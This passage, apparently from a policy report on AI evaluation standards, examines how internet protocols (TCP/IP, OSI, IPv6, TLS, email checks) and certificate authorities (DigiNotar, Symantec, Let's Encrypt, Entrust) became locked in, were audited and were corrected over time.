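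Models of network effects barely fit auditing, because a company gains little when another uses the same auditor, beyond the reassurance of a familiar name. The risk lies in the relationship between the auditor and whoever pays it, and neither a converter nor open code reduces that risk.

None of the formal models includes the effort people put into learning a standards body's procedures. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compares the information channels and codes an organisation needs to function with durable capital equipment. People learn a procedure, come to expect it of each other and build their own routines around it, and all of this loses its value if the procedure changes. A committee that writes an AI testing standard makes this kind of investment from its first meeting, as do auditors who train their staff on the standard's terms. They may resist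 a revision even if the document is free to read and open to comment, because the people who know the standard best would have the most to relearn.

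## Historical evidence from internet protocols

A protocol is a set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Like a result format in AI evaluation, it has little value to anyone who adopts it alone, so the history of internet protocols is a good place to look for lock-in. The internet's protocols were free to read and use, and they beat a rival that had the support of governments on three continents. This is the favourite example of people who believe that openness at the start leads to good standards, but the rival was formally open too, and engineers are still working around defects in the winning protocols forty years later.

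### TCP/IP against OSI

*The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces both sides back to the International Network Working Group, which began in 1972 with Vint Cerf as chairman and American, British and French members. After three years of debate the group agreed on a design, which Cerf and the French engineer Louis Pouzin submitted to the international standards committee for telephony. The committee rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as chairman and left this open international process for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he and Robert Kahn directed the work on TCP/IP among a small circle of the agency's own contractors. IP puts an address on each packet of data and moves it between networks, and TCP checks that all the packets arrive and puts them in order.

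Many of the others joined a committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) created in 1977 to write a rival set of protocols, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The British computer industry had proposed it, and "open" meant open to competition with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Any interested party had the right to take part, including IBM, whose delegates skilfully steered the discussion towards the company's interests. The computer engineers wanted packets to travel independently, while the telephone engineers wanted a connection set up in advance, like a phone call. The committee put both into the standard as options, which made it larger and more complex. Every document had to pass through four stages, and delegates argued even over the difference between "will comply" and "should comply".

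The two camps also distributed their work differently. TCP/IP's specifications appeared as Requests for Comments (RFCs), a numbered series of memos that anyone could copy for free. Manufacturers had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. In the early 1980s, ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including the version of Unix developed at the University of California, Berkeley. OSI had much less to offer at that point. The National Research Council (1985) reported that OSI products would be on the market "soon", and Berkeley's Unix added OSI code only around 1990. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a computing director had to choose between something free that "you just have to load" and something more complete but expensive.

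| Kind of openness | TCP/IP | OSI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Free to copy | On sale to anyone, on paper |
| Code | Free from the early 1980s, at ARPA's expense | Mostly commercial, and late |
| Process | ARPA's contractors at first, all comers later | Any interested party from the start |

Open results have no real counterpart here, because a protocol does not produce scores. TCP/IP's early advantage in openness was in its specifications and code, while OSI had the more open process. Russell calls that open process OSI's fatal flaw, because it let in incompatible aims and disruptive tactics. The corresponding chapter of his later book is titled *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014).

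Free code may not fully explain TCP/IP's success. TCP/IP also had a working network, a few years' lead and a sponsor with a large budget, and the code was free only because the sponsor had paid for it. The economics of lock-in suggests that someone has to pay to recruit users to a free tool, and in this case a government did.

### The purchasing rule that failed

In the mid-1980s most governments and large computer companies still expected OSI to become the dominant networking standard. The US government had paid for TCP/IP, which was incompatible with OSI, but the Defense Department accepted the National Research Council's advice to move gradually to OSI. In 1988 the Commerce Department made OSI a requirement for federal purchasing, under the name GOSIP.

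NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) states that, from 15 August 1990, agencies had to ask for OSI protocols whenever they bought network products or services that provided the functions those protocols covered. The head of an agency could waive this requirement if compliance would harm the agency's mission or cause a major financial loss. Agencies could also buy other protocols alongside OSI "for the indefinite future", so they could satisfy GOSIP by buying OSI products and still use TCP/IP.

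Bradner writes in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994) that the government set up a review panel because the use of TCP/IP kept growing despite the GOSIP requirement. He adds that the people who had to get networks running had been "voting with their designs for quite a while". The panel of nine agency staff concluded in May 1994 that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs, according to NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994). NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides* record that the panel also recommended that agencies treat the internet's standards as open, voluntary and international, which gave them the same status as ISO's. In May 1995 NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement, which had been in force for less than five years.

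GOSIP offers some reassurance that a government could drop a bad AI evaluation standard after writing it into its purchasing rules. The GOSIP requirement was easy to drop because TCP/IP was already working in the same agencies, so officials could see what they would use instead. The requirement would have been harder to repeal if nobody had built an alternative, or if it had forbidden agencies to try one.

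### Rough consensus and running code

The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, is the volunteer body that maintains most of the internet's standards. It has no members and takes no votes. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list, comment on drafts and come to meetings.

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how an IETF working group can reach decisions. If the group has to choose between two data formats and the chair asks whether everybody is happy with format A, several people will object, and the same will happen with format B. Resnick advises the chair to ask instead who could not live with A, and why. The group then examines each reason. It may change the design or persuade the objector that the problem is a matter of taste. If the objector still disagrees, the chair can declare "rough" consensus, provided the group has really considered the objection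 and has a technical answer to it. The objector can appeal the chair's decision.

Rough consensus depends little on how many people take each side. A proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against might not have it if the five have found a fault that nobody has dealt with, while one with five in favour and a hundred against might have it if the hundred have no technical argument left. Chairs sometimes gauge opinion in a room by asking each side to hum, which is meant to start a discussion. The other half of the IETF's motto, "running code", means that working software counts for more than a theoretical design. Resnick wrote partly out of frustration that many groups had slipped into something close to majority voting.

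The motto dates from a dispute in 1992. *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* (Crocker, 1993) describes how the dispute arose. During 1991 engineers became alarmed that the internet was running out of addresses. One working group found a short-term remedy but could not agree on a long-term one. In June 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small senior committee, expressed interest in ideas from CLNP, OSI's counterpart to IP. Many IETF participants took this for a decision, but most of the board thought they had only given advice.

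The objections concerned control as much as technology. Partridge (1992), in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, warned that every later change to the internet's central protocol would need ISO's approval, and that ISO had quite different views on testing a design before standardising it and on charging for documents. He also argued that CLNP was about five years behind IP in sending one stream to many receivers. *Re: IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, a reply, argued that the IETF could publish its own version of CLNP as a free RFC and control the changes itself. Partridge had already objected that vendors would not want to support two versions.

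At the IETF's meeting that July, David Clark of MIT coined the phrase "rough consensus and running code" in a talk where he rejected kings, presidents and voting. He also warned in his slides that OSI had been yesterday's "standards elephant" and that today's was "right here", meaning the IETF. According to a review of Russell's *Open Standards and the Digital Age*, most of the cheering audience missed the irony that a small group had developed much of TCP/IP in a rather autocratic way.

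Russell writes that the engineers "sacked their leaders". Crocker, who chaired the group that rewrote the rules, describes a slower process, with some 20 megabytes of email and a November proposal that both sides could accept. The final say on standards passed from the Architecture Board to a steering group closer to the engineers. A committee of seven volunteers would choose the members of both bodies. Volunteers needed only to have attended two IETF meetings, and if more than seven came forward, a lottery would pick the committee.

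The IETF settled its celebrated open process about a decade after ARPA put TCP/IP into use, when the protocols were already spreading quickly. The process may well have helped maintain the protocols, but it cannot explain why they became the leading ones.

### Eight protocols compared

Because one contest is weak evidence, the table summarizes the eight cases that Thaler and Aboba examine in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218, 2008).

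| Protocol and purpose | Free code at first | Free specification at first | Open process at first | One party could start alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 (addressing), against Novell's IPX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Won |
| RADIUS (network log-in), against TACACS+ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Won |
| Web pages (HTTP and HTML) | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeded |
| SSH (secure remote access) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Succeeded |
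| NAT (sharing one address among devices) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| WEP (early Wi-Fi encryption) | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Spread widely despite weak security |
| WAP (early web pages on phones) | No | No | No | Hardly | Failed |
| Multicast between networks (one stream to many receivers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Failed |

Thaler and Aboba conclude that a protocol's early success depends most on meeting a real need and on benefiting early adopters even if nobody else has switched. Multicast was open in every respect but failed because every router between the sender and the receivers had to support it, and the companies that owned the routers did not benefit. WEP relied on a proprietary cipher and was badly designed, but people adopted it because it was the only protection available and anyone could switch it on at home.

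Openness matters most between close rivals. IPX was arguably a better design than IPv4 at first, and many people attribute IPv4's victory to the free code in Berkeley's Unix. TACACS+ also lost to RADIUS, though it was better in most technical respects. WAP had several competitors that were easier to deploy, and its owners charged royalties on two patents and a $27,000 entrance fee. Thaler and Aboba conclude that in most of the cases, technical quality was not a primary factor in early success.

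The evidence on open process is weaker than it looks. Thaler and Aboba conclude that an open process generally does not matter at first. Yet they count RADIUS's open maintenance process among the deciding factors, although they note that it was not open initially. They also rate IPv4's process as open, whereas Russell describes ARPA's contractors as a closed circle. Both may be right about different years, because different groups handled the early design and the later maintenance.

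For AI evaluation, this suggests that free code could well decide which of two similar harnesses prevails, since a lab can install either without asking anybody. A result format is more like multicast. If it brings no benefit until most publishers use it, publishing the specification will not be enough, and its designers will also need to make it useful to the first lab that adopts it.

### A switch in one day and a switch in thirty years

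Before TCP/IP, ARPA's network used NCP, a protocol that could not join separate networks together. ARPA planned to stop supporting NCP on 1 January 1983, and contractors who had not moved to TCP/IP by then would lose their connection. The transition plan, published in November 1981, also provided for relay computers that ran both protocols and passed mail and files between them until the deadline. Engineers call such a date a flag day. Thaler and Aboba say that it was manageable because the network had only a few hundred computers. It also helped that one sponsor paid most of the users and could cut them off.

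ARPA's deadline worked where GOSIP failed. GOSIP regulated what agencies bought, while ARPA controlled what would actually connect.

IPv4, which came into use in 1983, has addresses 32 binary digits long, allowing about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than there are people. In the mid-1990s the IETF defined a successor, IPv6, with 128-digit addresses. But a computer that uses only IPv4 can't exchange packets directly with one that uses only IPv6. This led to excess inertia on a worldwide scale, because a network that adopted IPv6 early still had to keep IPv4 running, so it paid for two systems and gained almost nothing until others followed.

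IPv6 carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013, according to Russell. *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6* (York, 2015) reported that just over 8% of Google's users connected over IPv6 by September 2015, and *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) reported that the share first touched 50% in spring 2026. That is an average gain of about four percentage points a year. At that pace, the last users would switch in about 2038, more than forty years after the IETF defined the protocol, though late adopters usually switch more slowly.

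Other measurements are lower. ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* cites 43% from APNIC, the address registry for Asia and the Pacific, and 40% from the network company Cloudflare. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, reports a share of only about 10% at a large traffic exchange in Seattle, the only exchange he checked. Adoption also varies widely between countries. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reports that Brazil reached 60% of users on 28 October 2026, after two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training. More than half of the website hosts measured are now reachable over IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes this largely to a few big companies.

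NAT, the address-sharing technique in the table above, accounts for part of the delay. It lets a whole household or office use one IPv4 address. A network's owner can install it without consulting anyone and benefits immediately, but then has less reason to move to IPv6. Economic models of lock-in suggest that converters between standards help alternatives survive. NAT is a different kind of compatibility software, and it slowed the move to IPv6 by making IPv4 easier to keep using.

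Some systems have now also switched fully to IPv6. *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google began to offer computing clusters that run on IPv6 alone. Large AI systems had been using up their private IPv4 addresses. The new clusters rely on translation software to reach parts of the internet that still have only IPv4 addresses.

Staying with IPv4 also costs money. Since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4*. That comes to about $44 a year per address. The charge gives individual customers a reason to switch regardless of what others do.

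Thaler and Aboba observe that the 32-bit address limit was far above the scale IPv4's designers had in mind, and that it began to matter only after the protocol had far outgrown its purpose. It would therefore be unfair to call the choice a blunder. Liebowitz and Margolis would class it as second-degree path dependence. IPv6's designers, however, knew that switching would be a problem, and one can ask whether they should have made their protocol easier to adopt gradually. CLNP would probably not have done better, because it was also incompatible with IPv4.

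### Mail and routing without identity checks

Security flaws seldom stop a protocol from spreading. Thaler and Aboba explain that attackers take little interest in a protocol until many people use it. The early web sent passwords in readable form and could not protect credit card numbers. Engineers added encryption and the web's certificate system later.

The internet mail protocol of 1982 let the sending computer put any name in the "from" line, and the receiving computer could not check it. This was tolerable among researchers who knew each other, but it enabled a great deal of fraud once the public began using email. Between about 2006 and 2015, engineers published three additional checks that let the owner of a domain state which computers may send its mail and what a recipient should do with the rest. For years many senders ignored the checks, since adopting them brought little benefit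 while few recipients enforced them. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require the checks from anyone sending bulk mail to their users, which they could do because most businesses need to reach people who use Gmail.

Routing, the process by which networks find paths for packets, also relied on trust at first. In the Border Gateway Protocol, which dates from 1989, each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours originally had no way to verify the claim. In February 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally diverted much of the world's YouTube traffic to itself for about two hours. Networks can now publish signed records of which addresses belong to them. These records do not yet cover all addresses, and they confirm only where a route starts, so networks can still accept a false path.

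Anyone could read the specifications of both protocols from the beginning, and many outsiders saw what was missing and proposed repairs. But being able to read the specifications didn't give anyone the power to remove the defect. Powerful mail providers enforced the repair more than forty years after the original choice.

SSH fared better. Its first version was vulnerable to attackers who placed themselves between the two computers, but a second version replaced it fairly smoothly. SSH could accept new authentication methods, and each pair of computers could upgrade without waiting for the rest of the internet. Thaler and Aboba conclude that a seriously flawed protocol can survive if its design leaves room for corrections, but tends to fail if the design is rigid.

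### When equipment blocks the changes

A protocol designed to be extended can still become hard to change. Traffic between a user and a website usually passes through equipment, such as firewalls and filters, that inspects it. Manufacturers test this equipment against the traffic they see. If a field in a message has held the same value for years, some devices will treat any other value as an error and drop the connection, even though the specification allows it. Engineers call this ossification. RFC 9170, the main document on the subject, published by the Internet Architecture Board in 2021, argues chiefly that an extension mechanism stays usable only if people use it.

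TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, is the best-known example. Every TLS connection begins with a message in which the browser states the newest version it supports. Version 1.2 came out in 2008, and for a decade nobody put a higher number in that field. When browser makers tried out version 1.3, some equipment broke the connection. The designers got around this by making the new version look like the old one:

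1. The browser writes "1.2" in the original version field and puts the true version in an additional field, which older equipment ignores.
2. The server's reply also claims to be version 1.2, and it repeats a session number as though the two sides were resuming an earlier conversation.
3. Both sides can send a message that version 1.2 needed and version 1.3 does not, purely so that the exchange looks familiar.

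TLS 1.3 became a standard in 2018 with these disguises built in, and it now protects much of the web. The old version field will probably always be set to "1.2". To prevent similar problems, Google's engineers also made the browser regularly add random meaningless values to its messages. Software that can't handle unfamiliar values then fails immediately, while its maker can still fix it.

Open specifications offer little protection against ossification, because the equipment makers could read the rules and departed from them anyway. A format for AI test results could ossify in the same way. If every lab leaves an optional field for the token budget empty, someone will write software that fails when the field is filled in. Labs can easily guard against this by filling in optional fields from the start, with test data if necessary.

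### Answers to the four questions

| Early choice, and who made it | Openness at the start | Defect, and how long it lasted | Who removed it, and at what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, by ARPA's contractors around 1970 | Specification | Could not join networks; about 13 years | ARPA, with a deadline and over a year of conversion work |
| GOSIP, by the US government in 1988 | Process | Required protocols that many agencies did not use; under 5 years | NIST, after a panel's review |
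| IPv4 addresses, by ARPA's contractors by 1981 | Specification and code | Too few addresses; a known problem since 1991 and still present | Nobody yet, and networks pay to run two systems |
| Mail without sender checks, by ARPA's researchers by 1982 | Specification and code | Forged senders; over 40 years, now less severe | Large mail providers, with the set-up cost falling on senders |
| Rigid handling of TLS versions, by equipment makers before 2018 | Specification | Blocked new versions; several years | Nobody, but the designers of TLS 1.3 disguised it as 1.2 |

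In both cases where a defect disappeared completely, a single body could end it by its own decision. Defects were not reliably briefer in standards with free specifications and code. IPv4 and internet mail were about as open as a standard can be, and their defects have lasted longest. Openness probably helped them spread, and their wide use made them hard to change.

These cases come mostly from the history of TCP/IP, which won out over OSI. If OSI had won, people might now praise its broad participation and blame TCP/IP's failure on a closed circle of defence contractors. Thaler and Aboba wrote for the Internet Architecture Board, chose their cases after the outcomes were known, and say they included only enough to justify their conclusions. Free protocols that nobody adopted are easy to overlook, and a few more examples like multicast could considerably weaken the argument for open code.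 The effect of ARPA's funding is also hard to separate from the effect of its openness, because no comparable sponsor paid for free OSI code at the same early stage.

Protocol failures are also easier to notice than failures in AI evaluation. If two programs can't exchange data, their users notice within minutes, which is why "running code" is such a good test. An evaluation harness can run without errors and still produce a score that means very little, as happened with the SWE-bench tests that rejected correct answers. Email without sender checks is a closer parallel to AI evaluation, because it worked well until somebody had a reason to cheat.

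## Historical evidence from certificate authorities

A certificate authority confirms to browsers whose website they are connecting to. Browsers need this because encryption hides a password from eavesdroppers but not from a thief who runs the website. Certificate authorities have sold this service since the mid-1990s. Each one pays an outside auditor to examine it every year. AI developers may end up with a similar arrangement, so it matters how well this one worked.

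### How a browser decides whom to trust

1. The owner of a website creates two matching keys, one secret and one public, and sends the public key to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the website's name. It then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the name to the public key.
3. A browser that visits the site receives the certificate and compares the signature with a list of authorities that came with the browser or the operating system.
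4. If the signature, name and dates are in order, and the site can prove that it holds the secret key, the browser opens the page.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) maintain the main lists of trusted certificate authorities, called root lists. An authority on a list can also let another organisation issue trusted certificates by signing an intermediate certificate for it. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counted about 650 organisations whose certificates Microsoft's or Mozilla's software would accept, though critics thought the figure was too high.

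A browser will accept a certificate for google.com from any authority on its trusted list, even one that Google has never dealt with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 150 authorities and each has a 1% chance of a serious break-in each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is broken into in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. A site owner who buys from a careful authority is still exposed to break-ins at the other 149, so customers had little reason to pay extra for a careful authority.

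### Early choices

Netscape, maker of the leading browser at the time, released the encryption protocol SSL (the predecessor of TLS) in 1995 so that people could send credit card numbers over the web. It took the certificate format, X.509, from the OSI family of standards, which otherwise lost to the internet's own protocols. An internet standard for encrypted mail had also used X.509 in 1993. Under that standard, each authority could vouch only for names beneath its own, which required one organisation at the top for the whole internet, and hardly anyone adopted it. Netscape instead used a flat list of authorities, which didn't require anyone else's agreement.

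VeriSign, which the encryption company RSA set up in 1995, became the largest authority and later bought two of its main rivals, Thawte and GeoTrust. An authority arranged privately with each browser maker to join its list of trusted authorities. In the 2018 talk *What's Wrong with the Ecosystem*, Sleevi, the Google engineer who then dealt with authorities for Chrome, summed up Netscape's terms as "Convince us and pay us" and gave the price as $150,000.

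The specifications were public, but only the authority itself could see which certificates it had issued, so a site owner had no way to find out that a stranger held a certificate in the site's name.

### How a paid audit became the condition of entry

The American and Canadian institutes of accountants published WebTrust for Certification Authorities in August 2000. They drew on a draft banking standard whose editor worked at the audit firm KPMG. That December, the European standards body ETSI issued its own criteria to support an EU directive on electronic signatures. Microsoft began to require audits in 2001, and according to Sleevi its main concern was liability. Mozilla followed in 2004 and was the first to review the audits in public.

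Certificate authorities and browser makers first met as the CA/Browser Forum in 2005. In November 2011, the Forum adopted its Baseline Requirements, a common set of minimum rules for website certificates. Auditors now check authorities against these rules under either scheme.

| | WebTrust | ETSI |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Whether management's claims about its work are fair | Whether the organisation and its systems meet each requirement |
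| Main period covered | The past | The present, with a duty to report later changes |
| Result | An opinion | A certificate of conformity |
| If something is wrong | The auditor qualifies the opinion | The auditor withholds or suspends the certificate, or grants it with repairs due |
| Who supervises the auditor | Accounting bodies | A national accreditation body |

Sleevi points out that WebTrust's designers expected users to read an authority's policies and decide for themselves whether to trust it, with the audit as support. Ordinary users never did this. Browser makers decided for them, relying on a document that accountants had written for a different purpose.

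### DigiNotar

Notaries founded DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 1998. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and many government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs a break-in at DigiNotar.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters through DigiNotar's public web servers |
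| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that issues certificates |
| 10 July | The intruder creates the first false certificates |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a broken routine test, which reveals false certificates, and starts cancelling them |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning that Chrome has shown him |
| 29 August | DigiNotar cancels the false certificate for Google |
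| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and most browser makers that have not yet done so follow |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The intruder took control of all eight servers that issued certificates, and Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. Somebody used the false certificate for Google to intercept traffic from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share an address and one person can use several.

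DigiNotar knew about the break-in for almost six weeks before the public did, and believed that it had contained the damage. It could not cancel certificates that were missing from its own records. Browsers can check with an authority's server whether a certificate is still good, but *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), explains that the normal response for an unknown serial number was "good". Chrome caught the false certificate only because Google had built in an extra check for its own sites, which would not have protected a bank's site.

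DigiNotar's weaknesses were ordinary. Prins lists outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers he examined, and a weak password that opened every certificate server because they all belonged to one Windows domain. Yet DigiNotar had passed its audits. The accounting firm PwC had certified it under the ETSI scheme on 1 November 2010, less than eight months before the break-in. In PwC's earlier WebTrust opinion, *Independent Auditors' Report*, de Bruijn (2008) reported only one fault, a missing "Business Category" field in the certificates, and warned that errors or fraud might go undetected.

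That clean record also had legal consequences. A Dutch rule presumed that a provider of legal-signature certificates complied with the law if it held a valid audit certificate, according to Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the court that heard the bankruptcy receiver's appeal. PwC withdrew its audit certificate on 21 September, citing the bankruptcy.

DigiNotar's receiver argued that the auditors had never objected to the single Windows domain or the lack of a central log. The Dutch regulator, OPTA, replied in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's silence does not prove that a security measure meets the standard. It added that it would have judged the systems inadequate even without a break-in. However, OPTA had no authority over website certificates and examined DigiNotar only after the news broke. An opinion piece in the Dutch trade magazine Computable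 (2011) discussed five faults and argued that the annual audit should have caught them all. It declined to blame the auditor, PwC, on the grounds that DigiNotar was responsible for meeting the standard.

DigiNotar's customers could not all leave at once. Associations of notaries and bailiffs, who used its certificates to register deeds, asked a court to keep the old ones valid until they had replacements. The court refused, but the Dutch tax administration kept some certificates in use for longer, with extra security measures.

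The browser makers could punish the auditor too, but were unsure how. *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability* (Schultze, 2011) started an online discussion about this. Asked whether Mozilla would still accept PwC's reports, a Mozilla representative answered "TBD". One participant proposed suspending an auditor for six months after a client's first break-in, for twelve months after a second and for life after a third. Another objected that Mozilla first had to find out whether the audit was careless, DigiNotar had hidden something, or the audit criteria had a gap. Schultze suggested publishing more of the audit documents than a one-page statement.

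### Public logs

Later in 2011, Google engineers proposed a different remedy, which RFC 6962 described in 2013 under the name Certificate Transparency. It is meant to make every certificate public so that site owners can find false ones themselves.

1. Before it issues a certificate, the authority sends a draft to two or more public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
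3. The authority normally includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks enough timestamps from logs it recognises.
5. Site owners, or services that they hire, search the logs for certificates that they did not order.

The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. This relies on hashes, short fingerprints of data that change completely if a single character changes. With eight certificates, the log computes a hash of each one, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one "root" hash is left. To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of certificate 4, the hash that covers 1 and 2, and the hash that covers 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with certificate 3 and check that the result equals the root.

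The number of hashes in such a proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, so a proof takes three hashes for eight certificates and about 30 for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so monitors need to compare the signed roots they receive.

The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. Site owners can also publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for their names, and since 2017 authorities have had to check it. But a hacked or dishonest authority can ignore the owner's list, so the weakness of the flat root list remains.

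Logging was voluntary at first. From 2015 Chrome required it for Extended Validation certificates, an expensive type for which authorities check the applicant's legal identity. Chrome then extended the rule to all certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple adopted a similar requirement that October, and Firefox did so on desktop computers in 2025.

### Symantec

Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates that were valid at the start of 2015. That September, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not ordered. A Symantec employee had created it as a test.

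*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Symantec first admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another internal audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Most of the 2,645 certificates therefore did not impersonate a real site, and the rules had permitted certificates for unregistered names until April 2014. But Symantec had been issuing such test certificates since 2009, and it could not determine how many there were even after it knew what to look for.

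Google required all new Symantec certificates to be logged from 1 June 2016, nearly two years before the general rule took effect. It also demanded a new WebTrust assessment. According to Mozilla's public record of the case, Symantec gave that assessment to KPMG, its existing auditor.

Symantec's audit reports for the year to 30 November 2015, as summarised in Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, list the test certificates, unauthorised employees who could issue certificates, and a failure to review system logs. Google had already exposed the test certificates by then, and Mozilla's summary mentions no earlier audit that noticed them. Earlier audits did note, two years in a row, that Symantec lacked proper audit reports for some customers that ran their own intermediate authorities. Mozilla admits that it did not object to any of this when it received the documents.

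Another problem emerged in January 2017, when a researcher searching the logs found suspicious certificates from CrossCert, a Korean partner that could issue certificates in Symantec's name. Investigators eventually confirmed 127 faulty ones. Symantec said that it had relied on audits to supervise its four partners, and the audits turned out to be poor:

- CrossCert had saved money by having its auditor examine only some of the authorities under which it could issue certificates.
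- Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. Its later audit found untrained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network.
- Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.
- Certisign's audits seemed to be in order, but the 2016 report was late.

Symantec conceded that both it and KPMG had failed to notice that required audits were missing. Mozilla also noticed that a bad report on a partner did not lead to a qualification in Symantec's own report, so someone who read only Symantec's report could miss the problem.

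The browser makers agreed to stop trusting Symantec's certificates in stages. Under Mozilla's plan, Firefox would start rejecting those issued before June 2016 in May 2018, and nearly all the rest that October. The first group dated from before logging was compulsory, so nobody could be sure what it contained. Mozilla postponed the final step by about two months because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used old Symantec certificates. Symantec had meanwhile sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

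Browsers took more than three years to remove Symantec after the discovery of the google.com certificate, but they removed DigiNotar within a week of the first public warning. DigiNotar's breach was far more serious, since attackers used its certificates against real people. But Symantec's size probably also protected it, because users would have blamed their browser if a third of secure websites had stopped working.

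### Free certificates

Before 2015, a basic certificate cost roughly ten to several hundred dollars a year, and somebody had to install and renew it by hand. Many small sites did without one. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority whose founders included people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan, opened to the public in December 2015 and issued certificates for free.

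Its low costs depend on ACME, a protocol that became an open internet standard in 2019. A program on the website's server asks for a certificate. The authority replies with a random code, which the program puts at an agreed place on the site or in the domain's records. The authority issues the certificate if it finds the code there. The whole exchange takes seconds, and the program later renews the certificate in the same way. Other authorities can also use ACME, which makes it much easier for a site to switch between them.

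A new authority is missing from the lists on old devices, which their makers may never update. Let's Encrypt solved this problem with a cross-signature, in which an established authority, IdenTrust, vouched for it. The cross-signature worked like a converter, since any device that trusted IdenTrust then accepted Let's Encrypt. Cross-signatures can also spread trust too far. According to Mozilla, Symantec cross-signed a US government network that included unaudited authorities, and browsers then seem to have accepted certificates from the whole network. Symantec appears to have been unaware of this effect for years.

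The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% in early 2020. By then Let's Encrypt had issued a billion certificates. It wasn't responsible for the whole increase, since Cloudflare had offered its customers free encryption since 2014, and Chrome began to label every unencrypted page "Not secure" in 2018. Its effect on price is much clearer, because anyone who controls a domain can now get a basic certificate free.

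### Entrust and shorter lifetimes

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, lost browsers' trust without being hacked. In 2024 it discovered that about 26,000 of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required field, and it was slow to cancel them because its customers would have had to replace them quickly. Entrust had kept up its WebTrust audits, but Google concluded that the incident fitted a six-year pattern of broken rules and unkept promises. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, and Mozilla made a similar decision. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

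The logs made this removal much less disruptive than earlier ones. Chrome accepted Entrust certificates whose first log timestamp came before a cut-off date in November 2024 and rejected later ones, so existing customers could keep using their certificates until they expired. Entrust could not evade the rule by backdating a certificate, because the date came from the logs.

Certificates also expire sooner than they used to, which limits the harm from a false one if nobody cancels it. In 2019 Google proposed in the CA/Browser Forum to cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers that voted were in favour, but the authorities rejected it by 20 votes to 11. A few months later Apple announced that its devices would enforce the limit anyway, and the other browser makers followed. When Apple proposed a further cut in 2025, no authority voted against it. The limit fell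 to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 days in 2029. The shorter limit also pushes site owners to automate renewal, since renewing by hand every 47 days would be a nuisance.

### The dispute over audits

Sleevi argued in 2018 that the rules written by browser makers, certificate authorities and auditors differed from what they wanted, and that the results differed from both. Some of his examples show how an early choice of words can persist. The Baseline Requirements required a "currently valid audit report", but a WebTrust report has no expiry date; only the seal that an authority may display has one. They also required a "point in time readiness assessment", which has no equivalent in the ETSI scheme. Both phrases came from drafts of the Extended Validation rules, written in about 2006, and the Forum had copied them from one document to the next.

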